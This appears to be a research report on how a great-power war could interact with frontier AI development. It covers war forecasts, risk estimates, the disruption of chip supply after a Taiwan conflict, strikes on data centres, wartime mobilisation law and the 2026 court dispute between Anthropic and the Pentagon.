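In the same survey, Aylward and colleagues found that slightly more than 40% of respondents expect a world war by 2036, and that 58% expect AGI by then, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". Of those who expect a world war, 43% think it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. The question on world war first appeared a year earlier, in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), which defined such a war as a multifront conflict among great powers. In that survey, 40% of respondents expected one.

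The 40% and 58% figures are the shares of respondents who expect a world war and AGI, so their product, 23%, is not the probability that both will happen in the same decade. If respondents who "expect" a war think it more likely than not, a 40% share is consistent with an average probability anywhere from 20% to 70%. The published shares also don't show how many people expect both events. Because they add up to just under 100%, it is possible, though unlikely, that nobody does.

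The sample is also skewed. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* lists 231 American respondents and one Chinese respondent in its full results. The survey is good evidence that many Western strategists take the possibility of a world war seriously, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely such a war is while advanced AI is being built.

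Metaculus asks, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In December 2024, 37 forecasters put the chance at 10%, with a range of 3% to 20%. By late 2025, 60 forecasters put it at 8%. The question belongs to the series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), whose questions assume, unless they state otherwise, that AGI does not cause human extinction. The 8% therefore leaves out futures in which a war led to AI that killed everyone, which are among the futures that matter most here.

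The wording also covers time after AGI is built. It counts a war that began four years after AGI as well as one that began before it, so the probability of a war before AGI must be lower than 8%. The forecast does not show how much lower.

Another question in the series, *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), stood at 30% in October 2025, with only 34 forecasters. If both numbers are roughly right, there are many possible futures in which AI undermines nuclear deterrence and no world war follows, at least for some years. That seems optimistic, because much of the argument for a lasting peace depends on deterrence. With so few forecasters, though, the gap between the two numbers might only reflect who took part.

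### The chance of an overlap

The longer forecasts can still give a rough probability that a war will overlap with the development of advanced AI. If a forecast puts the chance of war over T years at P, and the risk is the same every year, then the yearly rate is h = −ln(1 − P)/T and the chance of war in a period of n years is 1 − e^(−hn).

The Metaculus forecast of 22% covers about 23 years, which works out to 1.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of a world war is about 5% during five years of AI development and about 10% during ten. The 25% that Metaculus showed in June 2026 would raise the yearly rate only to 1.2%. Clare's estimate of one in three covers the 27 years from 2023 to 2050, which gives 1.5% a year, or 7% over five years and 14% over ten. The 2023 forecast of a 17% chance of a US-China war before 2035 gives 1.6% a year.

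The table shows these results and how they change if AI multiplies the yearly risk by two or by five. Each cell gives the chance of war over five years and then over ten.

| Type of war | AI has no effect | AI doubles the risk | AI makes the risk five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War Three (1.1% a year) | 5% / 10% | 10% / 19% | 23% / 41% |
| Any great-power war (1.5% a year) | 7% / 14% | 14% / 26% | 31% / 53% |
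| US-China war (1.6% a year) | 8% / 15% | 15% / 28% | 33% / 55% |

The multipliers are examples, since nobody has measured how much AI raises the risk of war. They affect the estimate more than the choice of forecast does. Switching from the strictest definition in the table to the loosest changes the five-year figure by about two percentage points, while a fivefold increase in risk adds at least 18 points. A fivefold increase would probably require the leaders of at least one government to believe for years that AI was about to leave them defenceless.

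The forecasts may already include some of AI's effect. Metaculus users list the approach of AGI among the main reasons to expect a world war, so doubling their figure would count part of that effect twice. Clare also took competition over AI into account. The first column is therefore too low only if these forecasters underestimated how much AI would strain relations between the great powers.

Answers to the question about the years after AGI are weak evidence that these forecasters do not expect AI to multiply the risk of a world war. If AGI arrived in 2030, their 8% forecast from late 2025 would cover about ten years, or 0.8% a year. This is below the general rate for a world war, though some of the difference may come from leaving out futures in which AGI causes extinction.

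The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. By the table's rates, a war between the United States and China is more likely in any given year than a great-power war of any kind, which is impossible. The forecasts would be consistent if the risk were concentrated in the years before 2035. In that case, a period of AI development that starts now would be riskier than the constant rates imply.

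### How much harm such a war might do

Forecasters disagree widely about how deadly a third world war would be. Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021) assumes that such a war happens by 2050. The median forecast was a fall of 4.65%, equal to nearly 400 million people today, compared with the roughly 3% of the world's population killed in the Second World War. The middle half of the forecast ran from 1.25% to 38.5%, and only 26 people contributed to it.

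Past wars suggest why the range is so wide, since most were small but a few were enormous. Among the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data, the median number of battle deaths is 8,000 and the average is 334,000. Braumoeller fitted a power law to these deaths, a curve on which larger wars become steadily rarer but never impossible. It implied that any war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of growing large enough to kill everyone. With 50 wars in the next century, the chance of extinction would be about 1.5%.

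Clare considers 1.5% too high. A war that large would be more than a hundred times the size of the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop it earlier. The extrapolation is also doubtful because a power law gives a war that has killed 800 million people the same chance of growing tenfold as one that has killed 8 billion, which is roughly everyone alive. Other curves fit the recorded wars about as well but make the largest wars much less likely, and some imply a chance of extinction close to zero.

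There are also errors in the other direction, because the data leave out civilian deaths and include many wars fought with horses and cannon. Clare's own estimate of the chance that a war this century seriously damages humanity's long-term future ranges from 0.05% to 2%, a factor of 40.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity has about a one in six chance within a century of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers its potential. He attributed about a tenth of this risk, or some 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. This figure is a considered guess and does not come from a model.

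Clare's model is the most useful of these attempts for comparing war with peace. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which Clare published as poppinfresh (2022), estimated a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power war before 2100. More than 99% of that risk came from new military technology. The rest came from nuclear winter, lasting rule by a victor and a second disaster after the war.

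The technology part of the model has three steps: somebody invents a transformative military technology, a state deploys it, and the deployment ends in catastrophe. Clare thinks the first step is more likely than not. War makes the other two more likely, because a state at war has more reason to use a new weapon and is likely to use it on a larger scale.

| | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
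|---|---|---|
| Chance of deployment | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Chance of catastrophe if deployed | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |
| Combined risk, geometric midpoints | 0.15% | 1.6% |
| Combined risk, ordinary midpoints | 1.3% | 6.4% |

Only the first two rows are Clare's. The others illustrate what the ranges imply once somebody has invented the technology. A geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the two ends, and it suits ranges whose ends differ by a factor of ten or more. War makes catastrophe about eleven times more likely using geometric midpoints, and about five times more likely using ordinary midpoints, which are halfway between the two ends. War increases the risk either way, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how one reads Clare's uncertainty.

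The numbers in Clare's model are intuitions, and Clare expects further research to change some of them by a factor of ten. Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated it". They pointed out that the model has no feedback loops, even though a new weapon can raise tension and make war more likely. It also leaves out smaller states that might build dangerous weapons, and regional crises that draw in the great powers, as the Balkans did in 1914.

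Clare's model covers every kind of new military technology, from biological weapons to directed-energy weapons, and Clare describes AI's share of the risk as an open question. Ord's figure does not separate out AI built in wartime either. The comparison between the two columns also does not isolate the effect of war. A world that ends up at war was probably tense and heavily armed beforehand, so some of the extra danger would have existed without any fighting. Clare left the effects of tension out of the model because they were too uncertain to estimate.

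The ratios can still be used to estimate how likely war must be to account for most of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that they applied to the years in which companies are building advanced AI. If war makes catastrophe eleven times more likely, half the risk comes from war when the chance of war is one in twelve, or about 8%. If war makes it five times more likely, that threshold is one in six, or about 17%. Before adding any effect from AI, the three forecasts put the chance of war over ten years at 10% to 15%, which is between the two thresholds. If AI doubled the yearly risk of war, all three forecasts would exceed both thresholds.

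## What war would do to the supply of chips and computing power

A war over Taiwan would stop most production of new AI chips, perhaps for years, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. AI companies would have about as much compute as before the war but could expect to gain little more. The United States would lose more new supply than China, though it would start with a far larger stock of chips. These conclusions rest on market data and arithmetic, because no war has cut off a leading chip industry. The only recent precedent is for attacks on data centres, which happened in the Iran war of 2026.

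### From chip design to data centre

Several countries contribute to every AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models. American companies do most of the design. One of them, Nvidia, supplies about 86% of the world's accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints.

Nvidia sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon. TSMC then joins the finished logic chip to stacks of fast, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called packaging. It does roughly 90% of the world's advanced packaging. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats logic, packaging and HBM as the three critical inputs. A shortage of any one of them limits output.

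Taiwan's share of logic chip production depends on which chips are counted. RAND gives the usual figure, 92%, as TSMC's share of logic chips of ten nanometres or smaller. For a broader category of advanced chips, the market research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share at 71% in 2021, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. The narrower category matters more for AI. TSMC made over 90% of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, DW reports, although a few of its chips now come from Arizona.

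TSMC in turn depends on foreign suppliers. Its most advanced processes need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. China dominates the market for rare-earth minerals. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debate focuses on chips, models and cloud services and neglects raw materials, components and energy. After the chips are packaged, companies such as Foxconn build them into servers, again largely in Taiwan. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

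Making chips in Arizona does not by itself end US dependence on Taiwan. Michigan Public (2025) reported that TSMC's first plant there reached high-volume production in late 2024, and that the company plans six chip plants and two packaging plants. But in spring 2026 companies still had to send American-made chips to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

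Samsung and Intel are also building American plants. All these projects should raise US chip capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Its share of advanced chips, as TrendForce defines them, would be above 20%. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan has called a shift of that size "impossible". Semafor reports that TSMC will also make more advanced chips at a new plant in Japan than it first planned.

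### Blockade, invasion and destruction

China could cut off Taiwan's exports without invading, by holding military drills, inspecting ships and declaring restricted zones until insurers and shipping companies stayed away. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, describes this strategy in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026). A blockade would also stop Taiwan's chip factories from working. Taiwan imports most of its energy, about 35% of which comes from liquefied natural gas, and its chipmakers need imported helium. Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk* reports that Taiwan has at least three months of oil in storage. The rest of the world has no strategic reserve of chips comparable to its oil reserves.

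The plants would survive a blockade, so production could recover fairly quickly once the blockade ended. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might use Taiwanese chip production as leverage, and that the United States might loosen its export controls as part of a settlement to end the blockade. China could then come out of the crisis with more chips than it had before.

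An invasion would do more damage to the plants. The essay predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the industry in a shooting war. If China captured some factories intact, it would still need TSMC's engineers, whose knowledge gives the company much of its advantage, and foreign companies to supply and service the machines. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that dependence on ASML might deter a war over Taiwan. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the AI boom and would want it even if it made no chips.

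The essay cites estimates of the recovery time after destruction that range from 20 months to about 15 years. The lower estimate is how long other companies would need to catch up with TSMC, and the higher one comes from a discussion in which world production of microprocessors falls back to the level of the early 2000s. Twenty months looks optimistic, because TSMC needed about four years after announcing its Arizona project in 2020 to reach high-volume production at the first plant, even with its engineers and suppliers in Taiwan unharmed. A wartime government might speed up permits and spend more, but it would lack much of the help those engineers and suppliers provided.

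Money would also become scarce. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Many of the private investors who fund American AI would have heavy losses elsewhere.

### How much compute would be left

War could cut the flow of new chips, and so slow the growth of computing power for AI, without shrinking the stock already installed. Suppose installed compute stands at 100 when war begins and would otherwise double every year, reaching 200 after one year and 400 after two. If the war cuts new additions to a tenth of the first year's planned level, from 100 to 10 a year, the stock still grows, but it reaches only 120 after two years and almost all the expected growth is lost.

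Current growth is faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, from 100 to 250 in one year and to 625 the next. Planned additions in the first of those years would be 150. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so losing the island would cut those additions to roughly 15.

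| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 250 | 625 |
| Taiwan's plants destroyed, 15 added a year | 115 | 130 |
| Plants elsewhere keep additions at half the planned level, 75 a year | 175 | 250 |
| One-year blockade, then 150 added in the second year | 115 | 265 |

A year-long blockade would set compute back by about a year. Destruction would be far worse, since two years of wartime growth would add only as much compute as three or four months of peacetime growth. The figure in the first row may be too high, because Epoch AI sees some sign that growth is slowing, though the slowdown is not statistically significant.

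Companies take time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running by then. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024.) If a war stopped deliveries, installing a similar backlog would keep capacity growing for some months.

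Chips also wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because AI hardware lasts several years and new chips soon outnumber the old ones. With so few new chips arriving, this would no longer be a safe simplification. If, for illustration, a tenth of all chips failed each year, the stock in the second row would reach only about 110 after two years.

Governments or companies could also reassign existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. About 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the American total was perhaps 11 or 12 million. Giving all of it to these three companies would have nearly tripled their compute, equivalent to more than a year of peacetime growth. The companies could also free more compute for a single large training run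 by serving fewer customers.

Concentrated ownership of the chips would make this easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. One difficulty is that the chips are spread across many buildings, while a training run works best on chips with very fast connections to one another. Banks, hospitals and the armed forces would also want to keep their share.

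Better algorithms would let companies do more with the chips they had. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips improve too slowly to explain most of that fall. A shortage of chips may even encourage work on algorithms. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that limited access to chips probably led Chinese developers to many of their efficiency gains.

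Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms make each chip three times as productive every year. Over two years of peace, effective compute would grow about 56-fold (6.25 × 9), or nearly six doublings. With Taiwan's plants destroyed, it would grow about 12-fold (1.3 × 9), or three and a half doublings. Progress would slow by about 40% by this measure, much less than the collapse in chip deliveries suggests. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing new algorithms.

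### Which side would lose more

The United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. China had about 1 million at home, and its companies could use nearly another million in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Counting both, the American advantage was about fifteen to one. But Epoch AI's trade data imply that China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, which would put the advantage closer to seven to one.

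The usual view is that the United States has more to lose than China because almost all of its new chips come through Taiwan. China has already had to prepare to do without TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad. Export controls have restricted China's supply in peacetime, so a war would change less for Chinese laboratories than for American ones.

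China's domestic supply of AI chips is still small and relies partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. Memory is now the tightest constraint. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

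War would also end most of China's access to foreign chips and equipment. Smugglers had brought in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. IFP calculates that a recent American rule could allow legal sales equal to about four times what China can make for itself in a year. In 2024 and 2025, China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. These machines are a generation older than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet ones. Those already in China would keep working for a time, but without foreign servicing.

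In a rough calculation of how the balance might change, the United States starts with 30 million H100-equivalents and China with 2 million, but China immediately loses the million it rents abroad. The United States adds 4.5 million a year, a tenth of what it would have added in the first year without a war. Applying Epoch AI's 1% figure to Nvidia's output, had that kept growing 2.5-fold a year, gives Huawei about 2 million over two years.

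| | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| When war begins | 30 | 2 | 15 to 1 |
| Two years later, memory limits Chinese output | 39 | 3 | 13 to 1 |
| Two years later, Chinese output has doubled each year | 39 | 6.3 | 6 to 1 |
| Two years later, neither side has made any chips | 30 | 1 | 30 to 1 |

The memory constraint affects the ratio more than Taiwan does. If the constraint holds, the ratio barely changes, but if Huawei can double its output every year, the American advantage shrinks by more than half. If each side destroys the other's chip plants, the advantage grows, because the United States starts with more chips. The war's effect is larger when compared with peacetime, in which the American stock would have reached nearly 190 million in the same two years.

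A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could reach about the same compute as the United States by cutting off the American supply of chips from Taiwan. On the numbers above, that would take until the fifth year of the war, even if Chinese output doubled every year and American output never recovered. It could happen sooner if a settlement gave China access to Taiwanese chips.

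Epoch AI has also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers the whole economy because it uses input-output tables, which trace purchases between industries. It doesn't necessarily contradict the usual view, since China could suffer more economic damage from a chip shortage and still lose less of its chip supply for training frontier models.

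A smaller American lead would leave less time for safety work before China caught up. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up a small part of a seven-month lead but most of a two-month one. IFP estimates that having 16 times the compute is worth about 13 months, which implies roughly three months for each doubling of the compute ratio. A fall in the ratio from 15:1 to 6:1 would then shorten the lead by about four months.

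That conversion assumes peacetime growth in compute, and the lead depends on more than compute. When compute hardly grows, a laboratory that is behind needs longer to close the same proportional gap. War would probably also end much of the copying that has helped Chinese companies keep up. The American lead in models could therefore grow even as the American lead in compute shrank. American leaders might not know whether their lead in models was growing or shrinking, since Chinese laboratories would have little reason to publish their progress during a war.

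### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026).

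Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, and says Iran confirmed it had chosen the target. The strikes took offline two of the three "availability zones" in AWS's UAE region. Cloud companies separate these zones so that a fire or power cut in one will not affect the others, but the separation did not protect them from an enemy who could attack two at once.

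The attacks were a limited test of how war would affect frontier AI, because they hit commercial cloud services near Iran. Epoch AI judged in an April newsletter that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. Most American AI chips are in the United States, far beyond the range of the drones Iran used. China would need long-range missiles or saboteurs to hit them. A missile attack on the American mainland would carry an obvious risk of nuclear war, and an American attack on data centres in mainland China would carry a similar risk.

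Data centres would be attractive targets because so few sites hold so much of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. One site that was previously the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

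Losing Taiwan would make every such site harder to replace. At its 2026 rate of production, Nvidia makes 700,000 H100-equivalents in about 11 days. If America could add only 4.5 million a year, replacing that many would use up the country's entire supply for eight weeks.

Cyberattacks and power cuts might do less lasting harm, because the chips could work again once engineers repaired the software or the grid. They would also be easier to attempt from a distance. The New Carlisle site needs about 1.1 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) argues that cloud companies must now defend themselves against well-funded attackers from several rival blocs, and that they rely heavily on their security staff's skill. Repeated attacks on power grids could delay AI development in both countries,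 even if neither lost many chips.

Companies and governments would feel pressure to spread their chips over more sites or to protect the largest sites with air defences, backup power and stronger walls. Dispersal would reduce the damage from any one strike, but it would make large training runs slower and harder to organise. Hardening would keep the chips together but cost more. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that drastic hardening could provoke a missile attack, but this would matter less once the two sides were firing missiles at each other and neither could easily replace the chips it lost.

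## Wartime mobilisation and government control of AI companies

A government at war would want to decide who uses the remaining chips, and both the United States and China have laws for taking charge of private industry. Hardly anyone has tested those laws on an AI company. A government could probably speed up one project for about a year by steering chips and staff to it, but after that the loss of Taiwan's chip plants would probably outweigh the gain. The evidence comes from the laws, a 2026 court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the record of earlier wartime research, and arithmetic.

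### What the US government could order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president place priority orders, which a company must accept and fill before its other work. Officials could order OpenAI to serve the armed forces ahead of its other customers, or order Amazon to rent its chips to the government.

It is less clear that the government could order a company to make something new. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may refuse a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it does not sell, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. No court has ruled on either argument.

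The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the government could claim so much of the country's compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners, but the result would resemble nationalisation. A literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but it is disputed whether it would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

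The Act also lets officials demand information. President Joe Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their plans for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The order did not require companies to run particular tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but a wartime president could restore it in a day. It is unclear whether "information" could include a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

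Courts would be unlikely to find that AI falls outside the Defense Production Act. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the Act's use to expand oil production and refining.

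A US president needs authority from Congress to seize a company, even in wartime. The Supreme Court ruled so in 1952, after Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress has granted such authority in some statutes. For example, the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces, and the Communications Act lets the president control communications facilities in wartime. Congress wrote both with factories and telephone lines in mind. Even if a judge ruled that a data centre counts as a plant, the government would need people who know how to train models, and neither law obliges them to stay. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let the president stop dealings with foreigners, such as cloud rentals to Chinese developers, but it gives no general power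 to direct domestic research.

Secrecy orders have a narrower reach. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid an inventor to publish a patent application, and in wartime the order lasts until a year after the war. But AI companies keep their most valuable methods secret instead of filing patent applications that officials could suppress. Classifying government-funded work would cover much more.

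### What the Chinese government could order

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and services and direct companies to switch to military production. In a war, officials could take over Alibaba's data centres or assign engineers from DeepSeek to military work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence agencies. Military-civil fusion, a policy Xi Jinping has promoted since the mid-2010s, prepares for mobilisation in peacetime by encouraging civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces.

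Chinese companies cannot contest a wartime government order in an independent court, so the limits on state control are practical rather than legal. These limits are untested because China has not fought a major war since 1979, long before it had an AI industry. Officials might slow down the best laboratories by interfering with work they do not understand, and they cannot requisition chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

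### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. When the company still refused the Pentagon's terms, the government tried to shut it out of military work altogether. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how this happened.

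American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance and had an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

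In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

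In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused. He argued that frontier models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together to improve them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He said Anthropic would help with the change if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

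The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Its spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but would not accept the restrictions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said the company had wanted commanders to phone for permission whenever they needed an exception.

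Michael also had in mind an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on broader grounds, arguing that a company that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

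At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing business with the company, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, which relied on two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

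Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She applied a 2010 procurement law against sabotage by an "adversary", and found that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access models the military was already running. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public.

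On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law, from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not read it as requiring a bad motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the court held that the military could not make do with old models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being branded a threat.

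Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War began months before the United States went to war with Iran, but the war affected the court case. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

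Both rulings still stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defence work, but the wider ban is void. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

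So far, Anthropic has kept its two limits. Keeping them did little to restrain the Pentagon, which could turn to OpenAI and, as Freedom Bunker notes, kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The company survived comfortably, and its record share sale in November went ahead.

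A great-power war would probably put a company under much more pressure. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other suppliers had models that were good enough. But when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, government agencies sought access to it despite the dispute. If leaders believed that only one company had a model that could win a war, they would have a stronger reason to compel that company to cooperate. Judges who deferred to the military during the Iran war would probably defer to it more during a war with China.

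### What made earlier wartime research fast

Compulsion would be worthwhile only if governments could get results sooner than the companies. The usual evidence that they can comes from the Second World War, when the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars through more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. *America, Jump-Started* (2023), by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, compares those contracts with later patents. Places that received more wartime money for a technology produced more patents in it until at least the 1970s, and gained more high-tech businesses and jobs. The comparison shows where and in which fields invention took place, but not how much the country as a whole would have invented without the war.

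Penicillin shows how quickly a neglected discovery could advance in wartime. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but nobody could make it in quantity until American government scientists and drug companies took up the problem in 1941. They found better strains of mould and learned to grow it in deep tanks. Output rose about 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. Officials also persuaded competing companies to share what they learned.

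Radar also began with an existing invention. In September 1940 British scientists brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that produced powerful microwaves. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened within weeks and had a working radar on its roof by early 1941. It grew to almost 4,000 staff and designed about half of the radar the Allies used in the war.

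The Manhattan Project took just under three years from the army's takeover in 1942 to the first nuclear test in July 1945. It cost about $2 billion, well over $30 billion in today's money, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories to make uranium and plutonium. Because nobody knew which method would work, the managers built several kinds of plant at once and accepted that some of the spending would be wasted.

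In all three cases the basic science was already known, but peacetime sponsors had paid for little of the engineering. War brought money, priority access to scarce materials, and scientists who left other work to join. Frontier AI already attracts money and talented researchers without a war. Anthropic raised more than twice the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost in a single share sale. Researchers compete to work in the field, and several laboratories are trying different methods in parallel.

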